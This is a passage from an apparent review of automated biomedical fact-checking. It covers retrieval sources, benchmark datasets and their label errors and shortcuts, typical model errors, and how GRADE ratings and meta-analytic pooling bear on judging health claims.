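Vladika and Matthes conclude that Wikipedia suits everyday health claims and PubMed suits technical ones. But on HealthFC, a system that always answered "supported" without searching would have matched the F1 score the verifier got with Wikipedia. Whether it used Wikipedia, PubMed or Google, the verifier refuted at most a fifth of the false claims, so these scores are weak evidence for preferring one source to another. Google did better on SciFact and on PubMedQA, a set of research questions taken from PubMed abstracts, but only because it could find the exact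 sentences the claims came from.

Wikipedia encourages its editors to cite systematic reviews, and the passages retrieved from it for these 327 claims mentioned "systematic review" 89 times. For the claim that regular vitamin C prevents colds, the system retrieved a Wikipedia sentence reporting that a Cochrane review had found no such effect, and it correctly returned "refuted". When it searched PubMed, it chose a sentence suggesting that patients might try vitamin C once they have a cold, and it returned "supported". That sentence also came from a Cochrane review, quite possibly the same one. The search had found an excellent source, but the system used a sentence about treatment to check a claim about prevention.

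A systematic review saves the verifier from combining trials itself, but it covers only studies published before its last search. Clinical guidelines also recommend what to do. They can disagree about the same trials, as they do on cranberry, so a verifier that finds only one guideline may report one panel's judgement as the state of the evidence. Adding authoritative sources does not fix a weak search. Kim and colleagues searched a collection that included guidelines and textbooks, and most of the passages they retrieved were still irrelevant.

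Most of these verifiers read only abstracts. One reason, according to Barone and colleagues, is restricted access to full articles. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, add that full papers are long and only sometimes available. A paywall therefore hides details such as the six women missing from the analysis of the cranberry powder trial, though it seldom hides a study's existence. No one knows how many verdicts would change if verifiers could read every paper in full.

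An index can also leave out whole papers. Vladika and Matthes started with 33.4 million PubMed records and dropped nearly 13 million that were not in English or lacked a complete abstract. They used the 2022 edition of the database, so their system could not have found the 2023 cranberry review. Searching PubMed live, as Saqlain and Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but a system's test results can then change from day to day.

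### When PubMed text makes verdicts worse

Pritam Deka and Prabhjot Singh, in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, measured how much retrieved text helps models compared with the evidence annotators had used. They combined five datasets into 17,803 claims and used 1,752 of them as the test set. For each test claim, a program wrote a PubMed query, a reranker ordered the results, and the top-ranked abstracts went into a fixed store so that every model saw the same text.

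The table gives the average macro-F1 for two kinds of system that return only a verdict. The classifiers, averaged over nine runs, were small biomedical models, such as BioBERT, trained on the dataset's own claims. The others, averaged over three runs, were general language models without that training.

| What the system received | Classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
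| Claim and retrieved PubMed text | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

A classifier given only the claim must rely on the claim's wording and what it learned in training, so a score of 0.547 doesn't mean that it checked anything. Retrieved text made the classifiers much worse and barely helped the language models. Reference evidence greatly improved both, which shows that they could use good evidence.

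Retrieval didn't help systems that had to write out their evidence as well as a verdict. The best language model score was 0.450 without retrieval and 0.431 with it. Further training on the dataset raised the best score to 0.483, but only 13 of the 40 main runs with models trained this way produced usable output.

The search put the known source paper among its top ten results for only 22.4% of the 477 claims that had one. This recall varied widely between datasets. It was 89.5% for PubMedQA, about 6% for HealthVer (a set of broader health claims), 5% for PUBHEALTH (which includes health news and rumours), and zero for SciFact and HealthFC. The zero for SciFact is probably a record-keeping error. Saqlain points out that SciFact numbers papers differently from PubMed, so comparing the numbers directly would never produce a match. It is unclear why recall was also zero for HealthFC.

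Recall also misses useful papers other than the original source. Deka and Singh therefore devised a measure called utility recovery, which compares the probability that a classifier gives to the correct verdict under three conditions:

utility recovery = (p with retrieved text − p from claim alone) / (p with reference evidence − p from claim alone)

Suppose the correct verdict has a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone, 0.9 with reference evidence and 0.3 with retrieved text. Reference evidence raises the probability by 0.5 and retrieved text lowers it by 0.1, so utility recovery is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. A value of 1 would mean that the retrieved text helped as much as the reference evidence.

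Deka and Singh cap this ratio at −1 and 1 for each claim, then average it over the claims for which reference evidence helps. They also add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. The cap matters when the reference evidence barely helps. If that evidence raises the probability only from 0.40 to 0.42 and retrieval lowers it to 0.30, the ratio is −5, which counts as −1. A claim for which evidence makes little difference can therefore lower the average as much as any other claim.

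The average was negative for all three types of classifier, from −0.11 for BioBERT to −0.20 for PubMedBERT. With BioBERT, retrieved text corrected 13.5% of verdicts and spoiled 28.2%. The results by dataset were very different:

| Dataset | Test claims | Utility recovery (classifiers) | Language models, claim alone | Language models, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.676 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
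| SciFact | 90 | 0.435 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.030 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.222 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.378 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval helped on PubMedQA and SciFact because their claims come from research papers, and an abstract in PubMed usually contains the answer. Many PUBHEALTH claims have no such abstract. For example, no medical paper was likely to settle the claim that a "Deep State" plot caused a train crash involving members of Congress. A language model correctly labelled this claim "contradicted", then switched to "unaddressed" after reading the PubMed results. PUBHEALTH makes up more than half of the test set, so the overall averages mostly reflect claims that PubMed was a poor place to check.

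Retrieved text can match a claim's topic well without being useful. The reranker scored its top results higher on average for HealthFC than for SciFact, but retrieval worsened the classifiers' performance on HealthFC and improved it on SciFact.

HealthFC is also the only dataset on which the two kinds of system moved in clearly opposite directions. Deka and Singh do not explain this, but the starting points probably matter. The classifiers had learned from similar claims, so their accuracy had room to fall, while the language models began close to chance. It may also matter that more than half of the full dataset is labelled "not enough information", because loosely related abstracts tend to make language models give that verdict. In Saqlain's test, a single poor search led the models to give it for 59% and 70% of claims, when it was right for 36%. On HealthFC that verdict would often be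 correct, even if the abstracts were useless. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since there were only 73 test claims.

Two biotechnology master's students then judged 100 outputs from systems that wrote out their evidence. They agreed on whether the verdict was correct in 69 cases, and judged it correct in only 13 of those (19%). Deka and Singh deliberately filled the sample with disagreements, wrong verdicts and suspected inventions, so the 19% doesn't estimate how often such systems are right. The result is also mostly about systems that didn't use retrieval. Only 26 of the outputs came from systems that did, and the students agreed on 19 of these, judging 3 correct. Agreement between the students was low (a kappa of 0.265). Two language models also judged the verdicts. One matched the students' shared judgement 86% of the time and the other only 20%.

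The study used only one retrieval method and one database. Its usable language-model results came from open models with at most 35 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Some prompts also gave different worked examples to the systems with and without retrieval. Deka and Singh accept that their results do not show a general failure of retrieval.

### When retrieval makes verdicts better

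Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, report that searching the literature made GPT-4 much more accurate at checking claims. They indexed the abstracts of 126,984 COVID-19 papers published up to January 2024 and had GPT-4 check 500 claims from social media and news, half of them true. GPT-4 alone was 85.6% accurate. Searching the abstracts once raised accuracy to 94.6%, and a version that could reword the claim and search again reached 97.3%. On 500 claims that GPT-4 had written from the same papers, it was already 96.0% accurate without searching, which left little room for improvement, and searching raised accuracy only to 97.8%.

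This was an easy setting for retrieval. Every paper was about the right disease, every claim was labelled true or false, and researchers had already studied many of the rumours. The answers were still sometimes off the point. When checking whether pangolins had passed the virus directly to humans, one version answered that the claim was true and then discussed a possible new wave of infections. For a claim about homemade oxygen devices, the search returned a paper on pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen but do not supply it. The screening instructions may have contributed, since they told GPT-4 to accept any document that shared keywords with the question and added that the test need not be "stringent".

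Across medicine, retrieval appears to help modestly. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 76%. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.4% with no retrieval, 86.9% with PubMed and 86.5% with Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site.

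Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models make poor use of what they retrieve. But scores would also barely move if the sources contained little that the models needed. On the one set of questions that experts had written from PubMed papers, PubMed text brought every model's answers noticeably closer to the experts'. The tests with reference evidence also show that models can use the right abstract when given it. Kim and colleagues found both faults in the same system, and removing irrelevant passages and rewriting queries improved GPT-4o's scores on two sets of exam questions by 3.4% and 6.6%.

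Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because the collection being searched didn't always contain the answer. It did for COVID-19, PubMedQA and SciFact, but often not for PUBHEALTH. Retrieval also helps less, and can do more harm, when the system already knows enough that its first guess is usually right. The remaining difference is how many times the system searches.

### Searching again, or not at all

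Wang and colleagues compared single and repeated searches using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on HealthFC. They left out claims labelled "not enough information".

| How GPT-5.2 got its evidence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60.9% | 84.2% | 53.7% |
| One embedding search of PubMed | 54.1% | 83.0% | 47.0% |
| Repeated PubMed searches, verdict only | 71.0% | 77.4% | 67.8% |
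| Repeated PubMed searches, full report | 72.5% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| Repeated Google searches | 74.0% | 72.6% | 73.0% |

A single search reduced accuracy, much as in Deka and Singh's classifier tests, but repeated searches of the same database, PubMed, improved it greatly. PubMed was therefore not the main problem for these everyday claims, although the two methods also differed in how they searched.

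Precision and recall (here averaged over the two verdicts) help to explain the pattern. With no search or a single one, the model's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts were usually right, but it often gave neither verdict. This always counted as an error, because every claim in the test was either supported or refuted. Repeated searches produced many more correct verdicts but lowered precision somewhat.

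A small model can learn to search well. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it for giving correct verdicts, using AND or OR in its queries, and finding abstracts that clearly supported or refuted the claim. They penalised it for inventing paper numbers and quotations. The model's accuracy on HealthFC rose from 70.3% to 77.4%, higher than GPT-5.2 achieved with any method in the table. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised it only to 72.2%.

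A model that can search repeatedly may find something loosely relevant and answer too soon. In Saqlain's test, the two models could search up to four times per claim but averaged only 1.4 and 1.7 searches. They recognised 33% and 42% of the claims for which the correct verdict was "not enough information", compared with 72% and 81% after a single fixed search and 78% and 86% when given the right abstracts. Overall accuracy was 62% when the models searched for themselves, against 53% and 49% with a single fixed search, but this gain was too small to be statistically significant with 100 claims. Saqlain suggests requiring a minimum amount of evidence before a model may answer.

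For some claims, it is better not to search PubMed. Deka and Singh simulated a selective system that used retrieved text only for PubMedQA and SciFact, the two datasets where it had helped the classifiers. The classifiers' macro-F1 rose to 0.567, slightly above the 0.547 they scored from the claim alone, and the language models reached 0.381. However, Deka and Singh chose the datasets using results from the test claims themselves, and a real system would have to recognise from the claim alone that PubMed is the wrong place to look. Even then, skipping the search only keeps the retrieved text from distracting the verifier. A rumour about a train crash still needs checking against news reports or official records, because without them the verifier is guessing from the claim's wording.

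## Deciding whether a study supports or refutes a claim

Once a search has found the right abstract, a model still has to judge how it bears on the claim, a task researchers call natural language inference. The verdict is "supported" if the claim follows from the abstract, "refuted" if the claim conflicts with it, and "not enough information" if it does neither. The verdict describes only how the claim relates to that abstract. If the abstract of a badly run trial reports that a useless herb cures colds, the correct verdict on that claim is "supported", even though the claim is false.

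### How a model compares a claim with a passage

A trained classifier, such as BioBERT, reads the claim and the passage as one text with a marker between them. It produces a score, z, for each verdict, and a function called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities:

probability of a verdict = e^z / (sum of e^z over the three verdicts)

Scores of 2.0 for "supported", 0.5 for "not enough information" and −1.0 for "refuted" become probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The classifier is trained on pairs that people have labelled. Its penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct verdict, here 0.24 if the answer was "supported" and 3.2 if it was "refuted". Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties. A classifier is fast and needs little computation, but it learns whatever predicts the labels, including accidental patterns created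 by the way people assembled the data.

A prompted language model needs no labelled examples. It receives the claim, the passage and instructions, and writes its verdict as text. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, for instance, prompted three open models to use only the supplied sentences and to watch for units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers.

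Developers can also train a small open language model on labelled pairs. A method called LoRA makes this cheaper by keeping the model's original weights fixed and training only a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, used a version of LoRA to train Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,008 examples. Training took about 35 minutes and cost $0.35. The trained model cost about $0.03 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $1.30 for GPT-4o.

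Comparisons between these kinds of model can depend on small design choices. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gave the same five sentences per claim to a DeBERTa classifier and to the open language models. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.316, and the best language model, Qwen3 8B, reached 0.794. But the classifier had no training on medical claims and read one sentence at a time, and a formula then combined its five answers. For each sentence, the formula multiplied the probabilities of support and contradiction by the sentence's relevance. It then added up the results and calculated support as a share of the two totals:

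support share = total support / (total support + total contradiction)

The system returned "supported" if this share was at least 0.52, "refuted" if it was at most 0.48, and "not enough information" only if it fell between the two. Suppose all five sentences are irrelevant, and the classifier gives each a 2% chance of supporting the claim, a 1% chance of contradicting it and a 97% chance of doing neither. The share is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67, so the system returns "supported". "Not enough information" was the correct verdict for half of the test claims, but the team had set the thresholds using claims for which that verdict was never correct. Much of the classifier's poor score therefore probably comes from the formula.

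### What SciFact, HealthVer and CliniFact measure

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built SciFact from sentences in research papers that cite other papers. Annotators turned these sentences into claims about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Most cited papers support the sentence that cites them, so an expert also wrote opposite versions of some claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not". Other annotators compared each of the 1,409 claims with the cited abstracts, chose a label and marked the sentences that justified it. A second annotator independently labelled 232 of the pairs, and agreement (kappa) was 0.75. The team did not label claims as true or false, which would have required a systematic review of each one. SciFact therefore measures how well a model reads an abstract when the claim is precise and written by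 someone with scientific training.

The claims in HealthVer are much closer to what people read online. For *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (2021), Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues collected 1,855 claims from Bing's results for 80 questions about COVID-19. They matched these with 738 extracts from research abstracts to make 14,330 pairs. Agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.76) was similar to SciFact's.

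Many of these claims are vague or make several assertions. If an extract supported one part of a claim and did not address the rest, the annotators labelled it "supports". For the claim "Vitamins C and D may help your immune system fight COVID-19", an extract about vitamin D alone could get that label. A model that reads the claim strictly would answer "not enough information" and be marked wrong. Sarrouti and colleagues also give an example that could reasonably have any of the three labels. The claim is that COVID-19 cases drop in warm weather, "but not much", and the evidence is that each extra degree reduced growth by 13 to 17 cases a day.

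CliniFact tests whether a model can identify what a clinical trial found. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, built 1,970 claims automatically from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. Each claim follows a template, such as "Topiramate is superior to placebo in terms of percent drinking days". A program labelled a claim "evidence" if the register listed a statistically significant result (a p-value below 0.05) for the trial's main outcome, and "inconclusive" if it did not. If the paper linked to the trial was only background reading, the label was "not enough information".

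CliniFact has no "refuted" label, which makes sense because a trial without a significant result has not shown that a treatment is useless. The claims leave out the population, so the dataset can't test whether a model can detect that a trial studied the wrong patients. Reviewers checked the program-generated test labels by hand and agreed with 80% of them. No one corrected the training labels, so perhaps a fifth of those are wrong.

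After training on CliniFact, BioBERT labelled 80.2% of the test claims correctly. The best language model, a trained version of Llama 3 70B from 2024, scored 53.6%. However, 227 of the 394 test claims are labelled "not enough information", so always giving that answer would score 57.6%. A large model that scores lower than this probably has a problem with its set-up. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, later did well without further training in the test by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues. In that test, 78% of the claims came from CliniFact, excluding its "inconclusive" ones.

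### Med-V1 and the limits of the labels

Labelling medical claims by hand is expensive, and even HealthVer has only 14,330 pairs. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce 1.5 million. GPT-4o-mini read a million PubMed abstracts and wrote two claims for each, one that the abstract should support and one that it should refute. A search then matched each claim with ten abstracts, giving about 20 million pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored each pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement).

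When a claim's abstracts received mixed scores, two stronger models, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, also scored the pairs. The team kept a pair if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point of it. A pair scored +1, +1 and 0 was therefore labelled +1, while a pair scored +2, +2 and 0 was left out.

To check the labels, three annotators with biomedical training independently scored 100 of the pairs, then agreed on a final score for each. The models' label matched the final score exactly for 74 pairs, compared with 54, 57 and 69 for the annotators' own first scores. This is encouraging, but the sample contained only pairs on which the models had largely agreed, so the result is weak evidence of the labels' accuracy on harder pairs.

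Jin and colleagues used the examples to train two small open models with 3 billion parameters each. The models first learned to reproduce the panel's explanations and scores. They then practised on the same examples and earned a reward for each answer:

reward = 0.5 × (2 − distance between the model's score and the label)

An exact match received 1, a score one point away received 0.5, and a score at the opposite end of the scale received −1. This practice raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from the first stage.

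The team tested both versions of Med-V1 on five datasets with 14,274 pairs in total:

| Dataset | Pairs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 340 | Claims written from research papers |
| HealthVer | 903 | Claims about COVID-19 from the web |
| MedAESQA | 9,106 | Statements in AI-written answers, with the papers they cite |
| PubMedQA-Fact | 500 | Research questions rewritten as claims |
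| BioASQ-Fact | 3,425 | Experts' yes/no questions rewritten as claims |

Training raised average accuracy from 0.511 to 0.728 for one version and from 0.515 to 0.732 for the other. The larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736. About 8% of the papers in the test also appeared in the training data, but removing them barely changed the results.

A model that is cheap to run had therefore matched much larger ones. Its errors suggest, however, that the task is not close to solved and that a model could score higher than about 0.73. Two reviewers examined 100 errors from each version, 20 per dataset, and judged that 68 from one version and 71 from the other were not real failures by the model. In most of these cases, Med-V1's verdict was acceptable and the label was doubtful. For example, one abstract described only how to make FISH images, which show where particular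 genes are in a cell, but it was labelled as supporting the claim that software exists for analysing them automatically. In six cases per version, the claim was too poor to judge. One was about "a popular treatment" for severely ill patients but did not name it.

The datasets also have different rules for claims that a paper only partly supports. One claim in MedAESQA was that four therapies reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the paper covered only two of them. Med-V1 answered "partial agreement", which counted as "supported" and was marked wrong because the label was neutral. The same answer would have been correct under HealthVer's rule. A model can't consistently get such claims right in both datasets without information about which rule applies.

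An accuracy of 73% means 27 errors in every 100 claims. If 70% of those errors are disputable, about 19 come from the data and only 8 from the model. A model that corrected all 8 would still score only 81%, and it would lose points wherever it stopped agreeing with a wrong label. Models of quite different ability could therefore get similar scores.

The true share of disputable errors could be higher or lower than 70%. The reviewers took the same number of errors from every dataset, and they could see Med-V1's reasoning, which may have persuaded them in some cases. They also looked only at errors, so they would have missed any verdict that matched a wrong label. About 30% of the errors they examined were real mistakes. In one, Med-V1 wrote that a paper did not directly confirm that febrile seizures make epilepsy more likely, but then classified the paper as supporting the claim.

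### Shortcuts in the data

Wrong labels can make a good model look bad, and shortcuts can make a bad one look good. A shortcut is any feature of the data that reveals the label without requiring the model to compare the claim with the evidence. The simplest way to look for one is to hide the evidence and see how well a model does:

| Dataset and model | Always giving the most common label | Claim alone | Claim and evidence |
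|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (RoBERTa-large) | 41% | 44.5% | 75.7% |
| HealthVer (T5) | 40% | 50.0% | 80.7% |

The wording of a claim reveals very little about its label in SciFact and somewhat more in HealthVer. Merging datasets can make the problem worse, because a model can learn to recognise which dataset a claim came from and which labels are common there. This may partly explain why the classifiers in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, which were trained on five merged datasets, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.55 from the claims alone. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues assembled a set with an extreme version of this problem, in which all the refuted claims come from SciFact and all those labelled "not enough information" come from CliniFact. Their models were not trained on the set and so could not exploit this, but a classifier trained on it could learn that a claim in CliniFact's template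 is never refuted.

Kumar found a more serious shortcut in the way developers often use SciFact. They give the model only the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, and a claim labelled "not enough information" has no such sentences. In the training data, the evidence field was empty for all 243 of these claims and for none of the others. A model can therefore identify them perfectly by checking whether the field is empty. Wadden and colleagues had avoided this by using the most similar sentences from the cited abstract as evidence for these claims. Sarrouti and colleagues pointed out the missing evidence in 2021, but Kumar measured how much it inflates scores.

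The table shows Kumar's F1 scores on SciFact for each verdict. The last column is the average of "supported" and "refuted" only.

| Model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Macro-F1 | Without "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on SciFact | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| BioLinkBERT, trained on SciFact | 86.8 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
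| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 82.1 |

Over three verdicts, Mistral averages (86.5 + 78.6 + 100) / 3 = 88.4, which is 2.8 points above GPT-4o's average of (86.8 + 87.7 + 82.3) / 3 = 85.6. Leaving out the third verdict lowers Mistral's average to about 82.6 and raises GPT-4o's to about 87.3, which puts Mistral 4.7 points behind. Even the original lead was weak evidence that Mistral was better, because only Mistral was right on 48 examples and only GPT-4o on 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

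HealthVer can test whether the models learned anything more general, because all of its "not enough information" examples contain text. The three language models Kumar trained on SciFact scored 86 to 88 on SciFact but only 36 to 44 on HealthVer. BioLinkBERT, a biomedical classifier, did even worse. Of the 727 pairs labelled "not enough information", it classified one correctly and 647 as supported.

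Kumar also trained models on 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested them on SciFact. Mistral did much better in this direction, with a macro-F1 of 69.3, and Kumar concludes that training on sound data produces skills that transfer. Results for the other models are mixed, and Qwen2.5-3B scored only 37.9, below its 43.2 in the opposite direction. HealthVer is also harder, since GPT-4o scored 53.2 on it. The results are strong evidence that models used the empty field, but they don't show that training on HealthVer reliably fixes the problem.

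HealthVer may also allow a shortcut, because most of the extracts in its test set probably appear in its training set too, paired with other claims. Its 738 extracts appear in 14,330 pairs, or about 19 pairs each, and Sarrouti and colleagues divided the data by claim. BioLinkBERT reached 81.9 on HealthVer with all 10,590 training examples, and having seen the extracts in training may account for some of that score.

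GPT-5 did worst of the prompted models in Kumar's study, with 42.4 on HealthVer, where it recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims. Kumar suggests that its training had made it too cautious. But Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning and did not prompt it to work through the evidence before answering, so these scores do not show its best performance. HealthVer's rule about claims with several parts also penalises a model that judges strictly.

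GPT-5 performed about as well on average as the other large models in the Med-V1 tests, but Jin and colleagues' HealthVer scores are not comparable with Kumar's because the two studies used different versions of the dataset. Jin and colleagues used a version like the one on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, which pairs each claim with a whole abstract, while Kumar used the original short extracts.

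### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published scores for late-2026 models on SciFact, HealthVer or CliniFact, but two related tests include models from earlier in the year. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study. The models answered each claim three times under each condition. The table shows how often they called the claims incorrect.

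| Model | No study supplied | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% |

Changing the prompt more than doubled the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5, the difference between prompts was larger than the difference between any two models in the same column. A model's score therefore means little without the exact prompt.

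All three models also scored higher without the study than with it. This does not show that reading the study made their judgment worse, because every claim was false and a system that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. The models may also have seen published fact-checks of these claims during training. The expected answer of "incorrect" is also debatable, since a model judging a sweeping claim about a drug only by a study of a few patients could reasonably answer "not enough information". GPT-5 gave that answer 47% of the time with the short prompt and 10% with the detailed one. Even with the detailed prompt, GPT-5 made the more serious mistake of calling a false claim correct 16% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 39% of the time.

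In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on a competition to check claims against tables and figures from research papers, some of them biomedical. The organisers made the refuted examples by altering the evidence, for example by changing a number or swapping two labels on a graph. Most claims therefore appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with the altered version. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a macro-F1 of 86.3 when it judged each example separately and got both versions right for 74.4% of the claims. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5 and 69.9%.

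Claude Fable 5 officially scored 98.2% on the hidden test. Each claim came in two versions, exactly one of which was supported, so the team chose whichever version Claude had rated higher. On the development data, this raised the share of claims with both versions judged correctly from 74.4% to about 96%. A patient with one claim and one study has no second version to compare, so 74.4% is a better guide to ordinary use.

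These data also had faults. In one example labelled as refuted, the only change made a p-value more significant, so the claim was still true. The development file listed the supported version of each claim first, so a program could find the answer from the order of the rows.

### Typical errors

Kumar examined the SciFact claims that only one of Mistral and GPT-4o got right, and in 2020 Wadden and colleagues examined their own system's errors. These examples show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common each is.

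Models can miss a reversed comparison when the claim and the evidence share most of their words. One claim was that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, but the evidence reported the opposite. Mistral seems to have matched the phrase "ten times" without accounting for which group had the higher risk. GPT-4o correctly returned "refuted".

Negation is hardest to spot when it comes from the design of an experiment. Wadden and colleagues give the example of a claim that the protein MVP makes tumours less aggressive. The evidence was that tumours progressed less when researchers removed the protein. A model has to infer from this that MVP probably makes tumours more aggressive, so the evidence refutes the claim. Kumar found that GPT-4o and Mistral still made this kind of mistake.

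Models also confuse similar conditions or substances. Sarrouti and colleagues found errors involving "diabetes" and "type 2 diabetic", and the results of a trial in people with type 2 diabetes may not apply to type 1. People can make the same mistake when they label the data. In another of Wadden and colleagues' examples, the claim is about blocking the enzyme glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase, while the evidence is about suppressing "6PGD". The example is labelled "refuted", but 6PGD normally stands for a different enzyme, 6-phosphogluconate dehydrogenase. If that is what the researchers studied, the right answer is "not enough information", and a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

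Language models also make mistakes with statistics. Mistral accepted a claim that combining nicotine therapies significantly increases the number of people who quit smoking, although the p-value in the evidence was not significant. A hazard ratio well above 1 is usually a bad result, but in a study of whether diabetes goes away after weight-loss surgery, a ratio of 9.29 is a very good result.

Finally, a model may answer from its training instead of from the passage. GPT-4o answered "refuted" for the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", which came with no evidence. The answer is correct, since statins lower cholesterol, and it is more useful to a patient than "not enough information". But SciFact counts it as an error, and a verifier that answered this way would give a verdict with no study behind it. Answering from training is also dangerous when a new trial contradicts what the model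 learned.

Telling a model to ignore its background knowledge would not work either, because it needs that knowledge to interpret the passage. To recognize that a study of *Drosophila* supports a claim about fruit flies, for example, it must have learned that they are the same insect. But background knowledge should not decide the verdict. Developers can check whether it did by running the verifier again with the passage removed, or replaced by one that reports the opposite result. If the verdict stays the same, it probably did not come from the evidence.

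## Weighing study quality and combining conflicting results

Reading an abstract correctly only establishes what one team reported. Judging whether the claim is true also requires considering how well that team ran the study and what other teams found, which many verifiers don't do. Med-V1, for example, does not assess the quality of the study behind an abstract.

### What a single study can't settle

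Whether a study supports a causal claim depends heavily on its design. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote an abstract reporting that adults with obesity who had weight-loss surgery got fewer obesity-related cancers than those who did not. The researchers observed these patients rather than randomly assigning them to surgery. People who have surgery may be healthier to begin with or have better access to care, which could explain part of the difference. The abstract therefore supports the claim that surgery is associated with fewer cancers, but not that it prevents them.

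Randomisation deals with this problem at the start of a trial, but bias can still enter later. Cochrane reviewers look for it with a tool called RoB 2, which covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing results, how the team measured the outcome, and selective reporting. Reviewers answer set questions about each area, rate it as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", and then combine the ratings into one for the whole trial.

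A well-run trial may still be too small to detect an effect, or its participants may differ from the people in the claim. The trial may also measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the one that matters to patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, two of them suppressed the irregular beats, but more of the patients taking those two drugs died than of those taking the placebo.

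### How reviewers rate certainty

GRADE, the system behind the "moderate" rating for cranberry, brings these concerns together. It is now the standard in guideline development, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome at a time, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or more levels if they find serious problems of five kinds:

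| Problem | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ without a good explanation |
| Indirectness | People, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | An interval wide enough to include importantly different effects |
| Publication bias | Signs that studies with unwelcome results are missing |

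They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

For elderly people in institutions, the confidence interval for cranberry's effect ran from a third fewer infections to 30% more. That imprecision alone could lower the certainty of the evidence from high to moderate, and serious bias in the trials would reduce it further, to low. Panels have to judge whether a problem is serious enough to lower the rating, so two careful panels can rate the same trials differently.

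### How inconclusive trials can add up

Reviewers usually combine trials using the logarithm of the risk ratio. Suppose three trials each find a log risk ratio of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.20. Each trial's 95% interval is −0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.20, or −0.69 to 0.09. This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.74 with an interval of 0.50 to 1.10. The interval includes 1, so each trial is inconclusive on its own.

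The simplest way to pool them is to weight each trial by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 25 here. The weighted average is still −0.30, but its standard error is smaller:

pooled standard error = 1 / √(25 + 25 + 25) = 0.115

The pooled risk ratio is 0.74, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.93, which is a statistically significant benefit. A verifier that judged each abstract separately and counted the verdicts would get "not enough information" three times and return that verdict. Ten more trials with the same result would not change its answer, although the pooled evidence would get stronger.

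This calculation assumes that the trials are unbiased, share no participants and estimate the same true effect, and that none are missing. Pooling biased trials only makes a wrong answer look more precise. The table shows what happens when one of the other assumptions fails.

| Situation | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
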